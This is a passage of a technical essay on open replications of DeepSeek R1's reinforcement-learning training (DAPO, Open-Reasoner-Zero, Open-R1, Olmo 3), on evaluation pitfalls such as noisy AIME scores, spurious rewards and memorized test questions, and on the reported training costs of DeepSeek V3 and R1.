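In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, reached almost the same result with a different method. They trained the same base model with PPO, the older algorithm that DeepSeek had replaced with GRPO, and used no KL penalty, no reward for format, and none of DAPO's special measures.

| RL on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
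|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48.1% | 92.2% | 55.5% |
| DAPO | 50% | not given | not given |

Like DeepSeek, Hu and colleagues found that PPO worked much better with its λ setting at 1 than at the usual 0.95. With λ at 1 and no discount for later rewards, the formula for the advantage becomes very simple:

Aₜ = r − V(t),

where r is the final reward and V(t) is the value model's prediction just before token t. Suppose the value model predicts 0.5 at the start of a solution. The model then makes an error, the prediction falls to 0.1, and the model notices and gets the right answer anyway. The first tokens get an advantage of 0.5, and those written just after the error get 0.9, so the recovery earns more credit than the opening. GRPO would give every token the same advantage.

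PPO also avoids the problem that dynamic sampling solves. If the value model predicts a reward of 0.95 and all the attempts succeed, each still counts as 0.05 better than expected. But PPO requires a second network, which here was another 32-billion-parameter model.

Hu and colleagues used 129,000 questions to DAPO's 17,000, and 64 attempts per question to DAPO's 16, so their result doesn't show that PPO is better than GRPO. They also finished training with 100 steps on about 13,000 problems that the model had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts. Their tests suggest that the number of questions mattered a lot. A model trained on only the 7,500 training problems from MATH soon stopped improving, while one trained on 57,000 questions kept improving.

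Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO both advertised their efficiency, but Open-Reasoner-Zero's claim is misleading. It needed "only a tenth of the training steps" that DeepSeek used, but each step used 8,192 rollouts, compared with DeepSeek's 512. Over 1,200 steps that comes to 9.8 million rollouts, nearly twice DeepSeek's five million. DAPO reported half as many steps as DeepSeek, each the same size as DeepSeek's, so it learned from about half as many rollouts, though it also generated many that it discarded.

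The scores of the smaller Open-Reasoner-Zero models support DeepSeek's advice to distill small models instead of running RL on them. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 17.9% and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 3.5%. DeepSeek's distilled models of those sizes scored 55.5% and 28.9%.

Training only on math and reasoning problems also raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of academic knowledge and reasoning, from 55.1% to 74.4%. Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version scored 69.2%.

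### Open-R1

Hugging Face had the most ambitious plan. Its Open-R1 project, which it launched within days of R1's release, set out to rebuild the whole pipeline in public. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company had a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 chips for its research and hoped to finish in a few weeks. The project page, Hugging Face's *Open R1*, divides the work into three steps:

1. Repeat the distillation, by collecting R1's solutions and fine-tuning small models on them.
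2. Repeat the pure RL that produced R1-Zero, which would probably need large new sets of problems.
3. Go from a base model to a finished reasoning model through several stages of training, as DeepSeek had for R1.

Hugging Face completed the first step on May 26, 2025, four months into the project. It released 350,000 checked solutions by R1 in mathematics, programming and science, along with *OpenR1-Distill-7B*, a model trained on them. The model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.3% for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size in the same tests. It was also slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, but behind on MATH-500, 89.0% to 93.5%. DeepSeek had trained its model on more than twice as many examples.

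That was still the project's latest announcement a year later. Hugging Face published code for running GRPO but never marked the second or third step as complete. By then DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero had done much of the second step on a smaller model. I know of no comparable open effort on the third step.

In March the project released 100,000 of R1's solutions to programming problems from Codeforces. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on them beat R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Models trained on another model's outputs rarely outperform it, and this one did so only on one narrow kind of task.

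Hugging Face also reran DeepSeek's tests on all six distilled models, which did about as well as DeepSeek had claimed. Its scores on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench were within about two and a half points of DeepSeek's. The gaps were larger on AIME, where the 32-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% instead of 72.6%, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 63.0% instead of 70.0%. Hugging Face attributed such gaps to chance, since the exam has only 30 problems and DeepSeek did not say how many attempts it used for each test.

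### What the R1 paper had left out

One week into its project, Hugging Face identified the training pipeline and the synthetic data as the missing pieces in *Open-R1*. Luo and colleagues added the exact settings and the training software to that list. DeepSeek published many of its settings with the Nature version of the paper in September 2025, six months to the day after DAPO, so readers can compare what outsiders chose with what DeepSeek had done.

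| Setting | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero | DeepSeek's R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | modified GRPO | PPO | GRPO |
| Weight of KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Upper clipping limit | 0.28 | 0.2 | not given (10 for R1) |
| Attempts per question | 16 | 64 | 16 |
| Rollouts per update | 512 | 8,192 | 512 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 20,480 | not given | 32,768, later 65,536 |
| Training questions | 17,000 | 129,000 | about 80,000 |

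Several of the outsiders' guesses were close to DeepSeek's settings. All three runs had little or no KL penalty, and DeepSeek's clipping limit for R1 was far looser than the textbook value that had held back the plain GRPO run. DeepSeek may also have avoided much of the trouble with over-long answers by allowing longer ones. But these are the settings for R1-Zero, and DeepSeek may have used others in its 32-billion-parameter run. Nothing in its published account matches DAPO's most valuable change, which was to replace uninformative questions. So it is still unclear exactly why DeepSeek got 47% and plain GRPO got 30%.

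The missing details did not delay anyone for long. DAPO came out 56 days after R1, partly because much of the software already existed. TinyZero, DeepScaleR and DAPO all ran on verl, an open-source RL program that its creators had described in 2024. Alibaba had also openly released strong base models, which helped.

The remaining gap was in scale. None of these groups ran RL on a model larger than 32 billion parameters, a twentieth of R1's size. *Ring-Zero* applied the R1-Zero approach to a trillion-parameter model in July 2026, a year and a half after R1.

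### Fully open models

Even DAPO was not fully open. Its code and questions are public, but it started from a Qwen model whose pre-training data Alibaba has never released. A fully open model comes with its pre-training text, its code, and copies of the model saved during training.

The best example from late 2025 is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. The institute trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters from scratch. The reasoning versions then went through three more stages: imitation of long chains of thought, preference tuning (in which a model learns to favor the better of two replies), and finally RL.

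| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 32B (not a reasoning model) | 4.6% | 0.9% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 32B | 70.3% | 56.3% | 61.8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 80.8% | 70.9% | 67.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | 80.6% | 78.1% | 57.5% |

Less than a year after the original R1, Olmo 3.1 Think roughly matched it in competition mathematics with a twentieth of the parameters. Olmo was well behind on graduate-level science, where R1 had scored 71.5%.

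The RL stage drew on what open groups had learned since January. Ettinger and colleagues started with GRPO and added DAPO's looser upper clipping, token-level loss and removal of uninformative questions. They dropped the KL penalty and, as the *Dr. GRPO* paper had proposed, stopped dividing by the standard deviation. They also tried leaving out over-long attempts, which had raised DAPO's score by six points, but found no consistent benefit.

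They also had to deal with a problem that the early projects had mostly ignored. One program generates the rollouts and another does the training, and the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical parameters. If the training program assigns a token a probability of 0.30 and the generating program assigns it 0.25, the update for that token is multiplied by the ratio 0.30/0.25 = 1.2, which is capped at a fixed maximum. This corrects for the rollouts having come from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

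The rewards were broader than in the early replications. About 105,000 questions covered mathematics, programming, following precise instructions, and general chat. Programs scored the first three, and another language model scored each chat reply between 0 and 1. Training on instruction-following alone made the model worse at chat, and mixing the four kinds of question prevented this.

Most of the computing power went into generating rollouts. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated text and 8 did the training, and those 8 were still idle three quarters of the time. Rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens, with a limit of about 32,000. Waiting for the longest rollout in each batch would have wasted up to 54% of the generating capacity, so Ettinger and colleagues started a new rollout as soon as any one finished. They also updated the model while rollouts were still in progress.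 Together with other engineering, these changes more than tripled the speed.

The first RL run lasted about five days. After releasing the model, the team continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 H100 chips to make version 3.1. This took about 113,000 GPU-hours, slightly more than DeepSeek used for all of R1-Zero. The score on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%. At $2 per GPU-hour, the extra run would have cost about $226,000. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of the original 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, mostly for pre-training.

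Olmo 3 is fully open, but it learned to reason partly from other companies' models. Some of the chains of thought it was trained to imitate came from an extended version of the OpenThoughts collection, which those companies' reasoning models had written. The preference stage paired replies from Qwen 3 32B with worse ones from a tiny Qwen model. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 on only the better replies lowered its AIME 2025 score from 58.8% to 52.8%, while training the same model to prefer those replies to the worse ones raised the score to 66.3%.

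The institute also released Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of 7-billion-parameter models trained with RL directly from the base model, for researchers who want to study RL by itself. The team removed RL questions that overlapped with the pre-training text. Nobody outside Alibaba could do that for Qwen models, which nearly every open replication of early 2025 had started from.

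## How much the replications prove

Most open replications relied on Qwen, trained on mathematics problems, and reported scores on AIME or MATH. They give narrow support to the idea that any lab with a decent base model can turn it into a reasoning model by rewarding correct answers. From March 2025 on, several groups tried to work out how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning (RL) and how much from Qwen, the tests, or how they were run.

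### Noise in a 30-problem exam

If a model has a 30% chance of solving each of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 30), or 8.4 points. Averaging ten runs cuts that to 2.6 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine small reasoning models 20 times each. AIME scores varied by as much as 15 points when only the random seed changed, the number that fixes a model's random word choices. Moving a model to a different computing cluster shifted its score by up to 8 points.

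They then retested published models, averaging ten runs on each AIME exam.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B, before RL | 28.7% | 22.3% | 84.9% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before RL | 20.7% | 8.7% | 64.3% |
| LIMR | 30.7% | 7.8% | 76.5% |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0% | 8.8% | 79.4% |
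| Qwen2.5-7B, before RL | 3.3% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 14.0% | 4.3% | 77.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 19.7% | 15.7% | 83.9% |

The Open-RS models were reported to gain 10 to 15 points, but they showed no significant improvement in the retest. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 shrank from 14 points to 8, but it also gained 8 points on AIME 2025. Open-Reasoner-Zero gained about 16 points on both exams.

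LIMR and Oat-Zero improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting by RL. Overfitting by RL can't be the full explanation, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 12 points lower on AIME 2025 before any RL. Either the 2025 problems were harder for it, or some of the 2024 problems were in its training data.

Many papers also made RL look better by starting from too low a baseline. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular RL papers and found that most had understated the starting model's score, for example by using the wrong prompt format or failing to recognize correct answers. In several cases the model scored lower after RL than the starting model did when tested properly. (Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*.)

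### What the base models could already do

Prompt format can greatly change a model's score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 when given only the questions, 50.6% with Alibaba's own template, and 0.0% with the template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero. They suspect that Alibaba's pre-training text included questions joined directly to their answers, which would mean these "base" models had already had something close to supervised fine-tuning.

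The apparent gain from RL therefore depends on the prompt template used to test the model before training. The 1.5-billion-parameter version averaged 33.1% on five tests with no template and 7.9% with DeepSeek's. RL brought it to about 40% in both cases when the training questions were suitable. RL thus appears to add about 7 points with no template and 32 with DeepSeek's, but most of the larger gain is recovery from a bad prompt.

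The problem with single runs also affects Liu and colleagues' own model, Oat-Zero. They reported a score of 43.3% on AIME 2024 from one attempt per problem, but it scored 28.0% in the ten-run retest.

They also ran V3's base model, which DeepSeek had trained into R1-Zero, on 500 MATH questions. The base model already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any RL. In a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", then gave the right formula for the number of entries. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. RL evidently made an existing behavior more common, so DeepSeek's first description of the "aha moment" as emerging from RL was too strong.

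### The length bias and Dr. GRPO

Some of the growth in answer length was also an artifact of GRPO's division by length, which weakens the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. The same division favors short correct answers, so each token in a correct 1,000-token answer gets four times as much reinforcement as each token in a correct 4,000-token answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a second bias. With 16 rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half are correct and 0.24 if 15 are. GRPO therefore gives the nearly solved question about twice the weight of the evenly split one. Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Its advantage is the reward minus the group's average, as in Moonshot's algorithm. It divides every rollout by the same constant, such as the maximum length.

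"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" compared GRPO, which divides each answer's loss by its length, with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't. In both runs, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers got longer as rewards rose, but with GRPO they kept growing after the rewards had leveled off. Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers with about the same accuracy. Five open-source PPO programs, including the code for Open-Reasoner-Zero, also divide by length, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. Longer answers in a replication are therefore poor evidence that the model has learned to reason better.

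### Rewards for wrong answers

In mid-2025, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer check with progressively worse rewards, down to a coin flip. The third column below gives the gain they reported over their own baseline of 49.4% on MATH-500. The last column compares the same final scores with the 64.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for the same starting model. This comparison is rough because the two groups used different test settings.

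| What earned a reward | MATH-500 after RL | Reported gain | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The most common of 64 earlier answers | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| A coin flip | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Measured against the higher baseline, correct rewards produce about twice the gain of random ones. That makes the result look less surprising, but random rewards should produce no gain.

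Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to write Python code and then predict the output, since it could not run the code. The model did this in 65% of its answers and got 60.9% of them right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code to more than 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 36.8% to 15.2%.

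Random rewards can strengthen a habit because of GRPO's clipping. The rewards raise a token's probability as often as they lower it, but once the probability moves outside the clipping limits, GRPO discards updates that would move it further out and keeps those that bring it back. With ε at 0.2, a token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, so it can be corrected in both directions. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, it can only be corrected upward, and likely tokens become more likely. When the researchers removed clipping, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for R1, which is so loose that this bias could hardly have helped there.

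Spurious rewards mostly failed on Llama and on OLMo 2, the Allen Institute's earlier open model. OLMo 2 improved significantly only when the rewards were correct. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a random-reward run as a control, but few of the early replications had done either.

### Questions Qwen had seen before

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame memorized test questions instead. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B added "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and correctly answered 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of the questions from AIME 2024 but none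 from AIME 2025, which took place after the model's release.

For a test that nobody could have memorized, they generated random arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. The answers often had long decimals, so they gave partial credit. For an answer a and a true value b, the reward was essentially

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

An answer of 10.2 when the true value is 10 earns 1 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.89. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve the model, and rewarding errors quickly ruined it.

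Long arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways besides being new, so the experiment doesn't prove that memory caused the gains on MATH-500. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar questions, which a model reciting answers could not do. But their results on AIME 2025 fit Wu and colleagues' account. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on that test, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, random rewards had added 10.2 points. Habit and memory probably both contributed to the gains.

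Later work has not settled how much of the effect of random rewards comes from memorization. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains the effect through clipping and entropy, using training questions believed to be new to Qwen, but Qwen could still have memorized the test questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers inside the model that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall. However, it treats any question that the model got wrong before RL and right afterward as leaked, which assumes part of its conclusion.

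Scores on MATH-500 and AIME 2024 are weak evidence for any method tested only on Qwen2.5. The evidence for R1 itself is stronger, since it did nearly as well as o1 on AIME 2025.

### Ten base models

The best evidence that the method works beyond Qwen comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train ten base models. Each model had the same settings, about 8,000 problems, and a reward only for correct answers. The averages below cover six mathematics tests, and the AIME scores come from 32 attempts per problem.

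| Base model | Average before | Average after | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 5.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 11.3% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 27.6% | 49.6% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.1% | 20.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18.5% | 36.1% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.3% | 55.2% | 0.3% | 15.6% |
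| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 37.2% | 59.5% | 8.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 43.2% | 56.8% | 3.4% | 14.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45.9% | 61.9% | 4.5% | 27.2% |

Every model improved, but not in the same way. More than half of the gain for Llama and Mistral 7B came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and neither made real progress on AIME. Mistral 7B's longer answers often turned into gibberish in several languages. Mistral Small's improvement is more convincing. Its MATH-500 score rose from 43.6% to 70.6%, and the share of its answers that checked a result or backtracked rose from almost none to about half. Qwen2.5's 7- and 32-billion-parameter models showed these behaviors from the start and changed little.

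The difficulty of the questions had to suit the model. On the hardest set, Mistral 7B's answers grew longer without becoming more accurate, as in DeepSeek's failed runs on small models. Qwen2.5 7B did worst on the easiest set. A strict penalty for misformatted answers also hurt weak models, because they lost credit for correct answers.

Retests support the larger gains but show that some of these scores are fragile. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 77.9% on MATH-500 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen after RL, close to the reported 78.2%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model they got 12.0% instead of the reported 59.0%, probably because Zeng and colleagues had used a simpler prompt with their smallest models.

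### Why Llama fell behind

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, investigated why the model families differed. They used TinyZero's code to train a Qwen and a Llama model, each with 3 billion parameters, on the Countdown number puzzle. Both did poorly at first, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

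Before training, Qwen was already much more likely than Llama to check results, abandon a failing approach, set intermediate goals and work backward from the target. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and repeated the RL. Llama then matched Qwen, even when every example ended in a wrong answer, so the improvement came from the habits rather than the solutions. Examples of the same length but filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, which rules out extra length as the explanation.

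Examples from the puzzle itself might teach habits that work only there, but Gandhi and colleagues got a similar result by continuing Llama's pre-training on web mathematics selected for these habits. Liu and colleagues found that RL barely helped a 3-billion-parameter Llama model until they trained it on more mathematical text. The difference between brands of model came largely from their pre-training text, and fairly little extra training could fix it.

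### When RL adds something new

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what data Qwen was trained on, so experiments on it can't cleanly separate new abilities from ones it already had. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Pre-training covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on problems of various lengths and measured pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. An attempt counted only if both its steps and its answer were correct.

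On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL made the models more reliable on a single attempt but didn't raise pass@128. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42 points on problems harder than any in pre-training. The gain vanished when the training problems were too hard.

RL could carry the models' arithmetic over to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, when simple examples of that setting made up 1% of the pre-training text, but not when the models had seen almost none. For the same computing power, adding a round of ordinary training on harder problems before RL raised scores on the hardest problems by 10.8 points over RL alone.

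These models had 100 million parameters, and R1 has about 6,700 times as many. Researchers still dispute whether RL gives full-sized models abilities that their base models lacked. But the pattern matches the larger experiments. Zhang and colleagues advise choosing questions that a model usually fails but sometimes solves, and DAPO's filter and Mistral's two rounds of selection had the same purpose.

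### Families, sizes and subjects

The replications show that RL with an answer check works across model families. It raised scores for Qwen, Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and OLMo models, and the gains from correct rewards are too large and too widespread to be explained by noise or leaked questions. But it does not work equally well on every base model. Llama needed different pre-training or a few good examples first, and a model with neither would gain much less than the Qwen results suggest.

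There is good evidence that reasoning training works on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Small models improved on easy problems, but in *SimpleRL-Zoo* only Qwen models with at least 7 billion parameters and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral passed 10% on AIME. Above 32 billion, the evidence still comes mainly from companies' own runs.

The evidence is weakest on the range of subjects, because all the studies in this section rewarded models for solving mathematics problems or arithmetic puzzles. Zeng and colleagues report that their models also did well on tests of general knowledge, science and following instructions. This suggests some transfer, but it doesn't test training in those subjects. R1 and Magistral provide better evidence for programming. Olmo 3 extended the rewards to general chat, but only after learning to reason partly from other companies' models.

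## What R1 cost to train

The open replications were cheap partly because Alibaba had already paid for the base model, and R1's cost likewise depends on whether the base model is included. The estimate of $294,000 covers turning the V3 base model into R1. The estimate of about $6 million is mostly the cost of training V3, and the estimate of more than $1 billion is what the company may have spent on all its computers.

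### The two training bills

DeepSeek gave no cost for R1 in January 2025 and first published one in the Nature paper that September. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (RL) took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, and R1's own training took about 80 more hours on the same chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. DeepSeek assumed an H800 costs $2 an hour to rent.

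The cost of training V3 had been public since December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a figure of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens of pre-training, so 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 55 days on 2,048 GPUs.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
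| V3: fine-tuning and RL for the chat version | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: RL | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: generating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

Reasoning training therefore added about 5% to the cost of V3, and more than two thirds of that 5% went on R1-Zero.

News reports often misstated the cost of R1. In January, McKenna (2025) wrote in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* that DeepSeek claimed to have made R1 in two months for under $6 million, but those figures were for V3, its base model. In September, the subtitle of Scientific American's report said that DeepSeek had made R1 for $300,000, although the article explained that this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model.

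### Whether the V3 figure is plausible

Many people thought $5.6 million was impossibly low. Outsiders can check it, because the computation in a pre-training run depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of text. The usual rule is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Epoch AI assumed that an H800's top speed was 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so DeepSeek's chips did useful work at about 23% of their capacity. That is unimpressive, and Epoch thought the real puzzle was why the run had cost so much.

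The likely answer is communication between chips. V3 sends each token to eight experts, most of which sit on other chips. Epoch calculated that over a slow network, the first of these transfers alone would add up to more than 11 days over the whole run, and each layer needs several. DeepSeek's engineers hid much of the delay by having the chips calculate while they waited for data.

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, did a similar calculation with somewhat different assumptions. By his numbers, V3's cluster could have finished training in about 14 days at full speed, so DeepSeek's 55 days again correspond to roughly a quarter of capacity. He concluded that the burden of proof was on the doubters. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas for training compute to predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million.

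That last calculation came to only $2.9 million, however, because it assumed a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. The $2 rate is also an assumption. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* points out that nobody outside China knew whether it was the going rate there, and DeepSeek ran V3 on its own cluster. But the price would have to be very wrong to change the overall conclusion, since V3 would have cost $3.2 million at $1.16 an hour and $11 million at $4.

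Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, noted that anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but only DeepSeek knows how many tokens it was trained on. Twice as many tokens would have cost roughly twice as much. Still, the reported 14.8 trillion is normal for a model of this size, and a much larger cost would be hard to explain given the model's design. If the run had cost $100 million at $2 per chip-hour, the chips would have been working at about 1% of capacity.

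V3 was also cheap to train compared with some American models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares its 2.8 million GPU-hours with the 30.8 million for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on the more capable H100. Llama performed about as well as V3 or worse. This comparison is better than most because it uses the same unit for both models and covers only training. Llama took about 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3 and uses about 11 times as many parameters for each token (all 405 billion), so V3's mixture-of-experts design probably accounts for most of the difference.

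### What the bills leave out

DeepSeek said in the V3 report that its figure excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see how much that part matters.) The R1 figure is just as narrow. The paper itself mentions a good deal of work that does not appear in its cost table:

- trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, for which DeepSeek used older A100 chips
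- the failed RL runs on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters
- the experiments with process reward models and tree search
- the comparison run on Qwen2.5-32B, and the fine-tuning of the six distilled models
- the salaries of the researchers and the pay of the annotators who rewrote and checked examples.

Some of these items may have cost about as much as the headline figure. The Qwen2.5-32B run, for instance, had about as many rollouts as R1-Zero. It also needed nearly as much arithmetic per token, since Qwen2.5-32B uses all of its 32 billion parameters for each token and R1-Zero uses 37 billion. The smaller model is easier to run, but this experiment alone could still have cost a large fraction of R1-Zero's $202,000.

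Salaries were probably a larger omission. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* cites a breakdown of the cost of developing frontier models in which research staff account for 29% to 49%, hardware for 47% to 67%, and energy for the small remainder. Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's workforce at about 150 and reported that it had allegedly offered some candidates over $1.3 million. If the average employee cost only $200,000 a year, the annual payroll would be about $30 million, about five times the two training bills combined.

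The $5.6 million excludes the computing power used for research before V3's official training run. According to Patel and colleagues, that research included several months of work by a team to develop the method V3 uses to save memory when it processes long texts.

### The cost of the company

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate. They believed the company had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek shares these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and they are used for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training.

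These totals are compatible with the low training costs. All the GPU-hours in the table above would occupy 50,000 chips for less than two and a half days, though the real time would be longer because many of the 50,000 are H20s, which are worse at training. The $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for each chip is also plausible. If the $1.6 billion and the $944 million both cover four years of constant use, each chip costs about $1.45 an hour.

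Neither the $1.6 billion nor the $294,000 is the price of R1. The servers can train many models over several years, and DeepSeek would still own them if R1 had failed. But a new competitor would have to spend far more than $6 million before a $6 million run could succeed. McKenna reports that Gavin Baker, of the hedge fund Atreides Management, wrote on X that such a run was possible only for a lab that had "already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on prior research".

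DeepSeek's fundraising suggests that staying near the frontier costs more than a few million dollars a year. In November 2026 the company completed a funding round of about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion), according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026).

### What the critics disputed

Most of the critics accepted that the run could have cost what DeepSeek reported. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, objected to how people interpreted the number. He called the idea that DeepSeek had spent under $6 million on its system "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because the company seemed to have given only the cost of the final training round (Sun and Mackenzie, 2025, *Google AI chief says DeepSeek’s cost claims are ‘exaggerated’*). That is correct, as DeepSeek had stated in the V3 report. Patel and colleagues also objected to the interpretation, calling the $6 million headline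 "wrong" and comparing it to quoting one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

Amodei accepted the $6 million figure, with the reservation about the token count, but rejected the claim that DeepSeek had done for that sum "what cost US AI companies billions". He argued that the billions are what American companies spend in total, and that DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different. He said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model he considered a fair comparison, had cost "a few $10M's".

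Amodei also thought V3 was no cheaper than the usual rate of progress would predict. By his estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold each year. He judged V3 to be weaker than the American models of a year earlier and counted that as another factor of two, so a model costing eight times less would be "on trend". If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only about five times cheaper. This argument is reasonable but uncertain, because the fourfold rate is a guess, the factor of two is a competitor's opinion of V3, and he declined to give Sonnet's exact cost. V3 compares much better on cost with Llama 3.1, which came out only five months earlier. A fourfold annual rate would explain a factor of 1.8 over those five months, not the actual factor of 11. Llama may have been an expensive way to build a model of that quality.

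Hassabis went further, claiming that Google's Gemini models gave more performance for their training cost than DeepSeek's, but he offered no figures. Epoch guessed that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in software efficiency. American companies have published too little about their training runs for outsiders to settle the matter.

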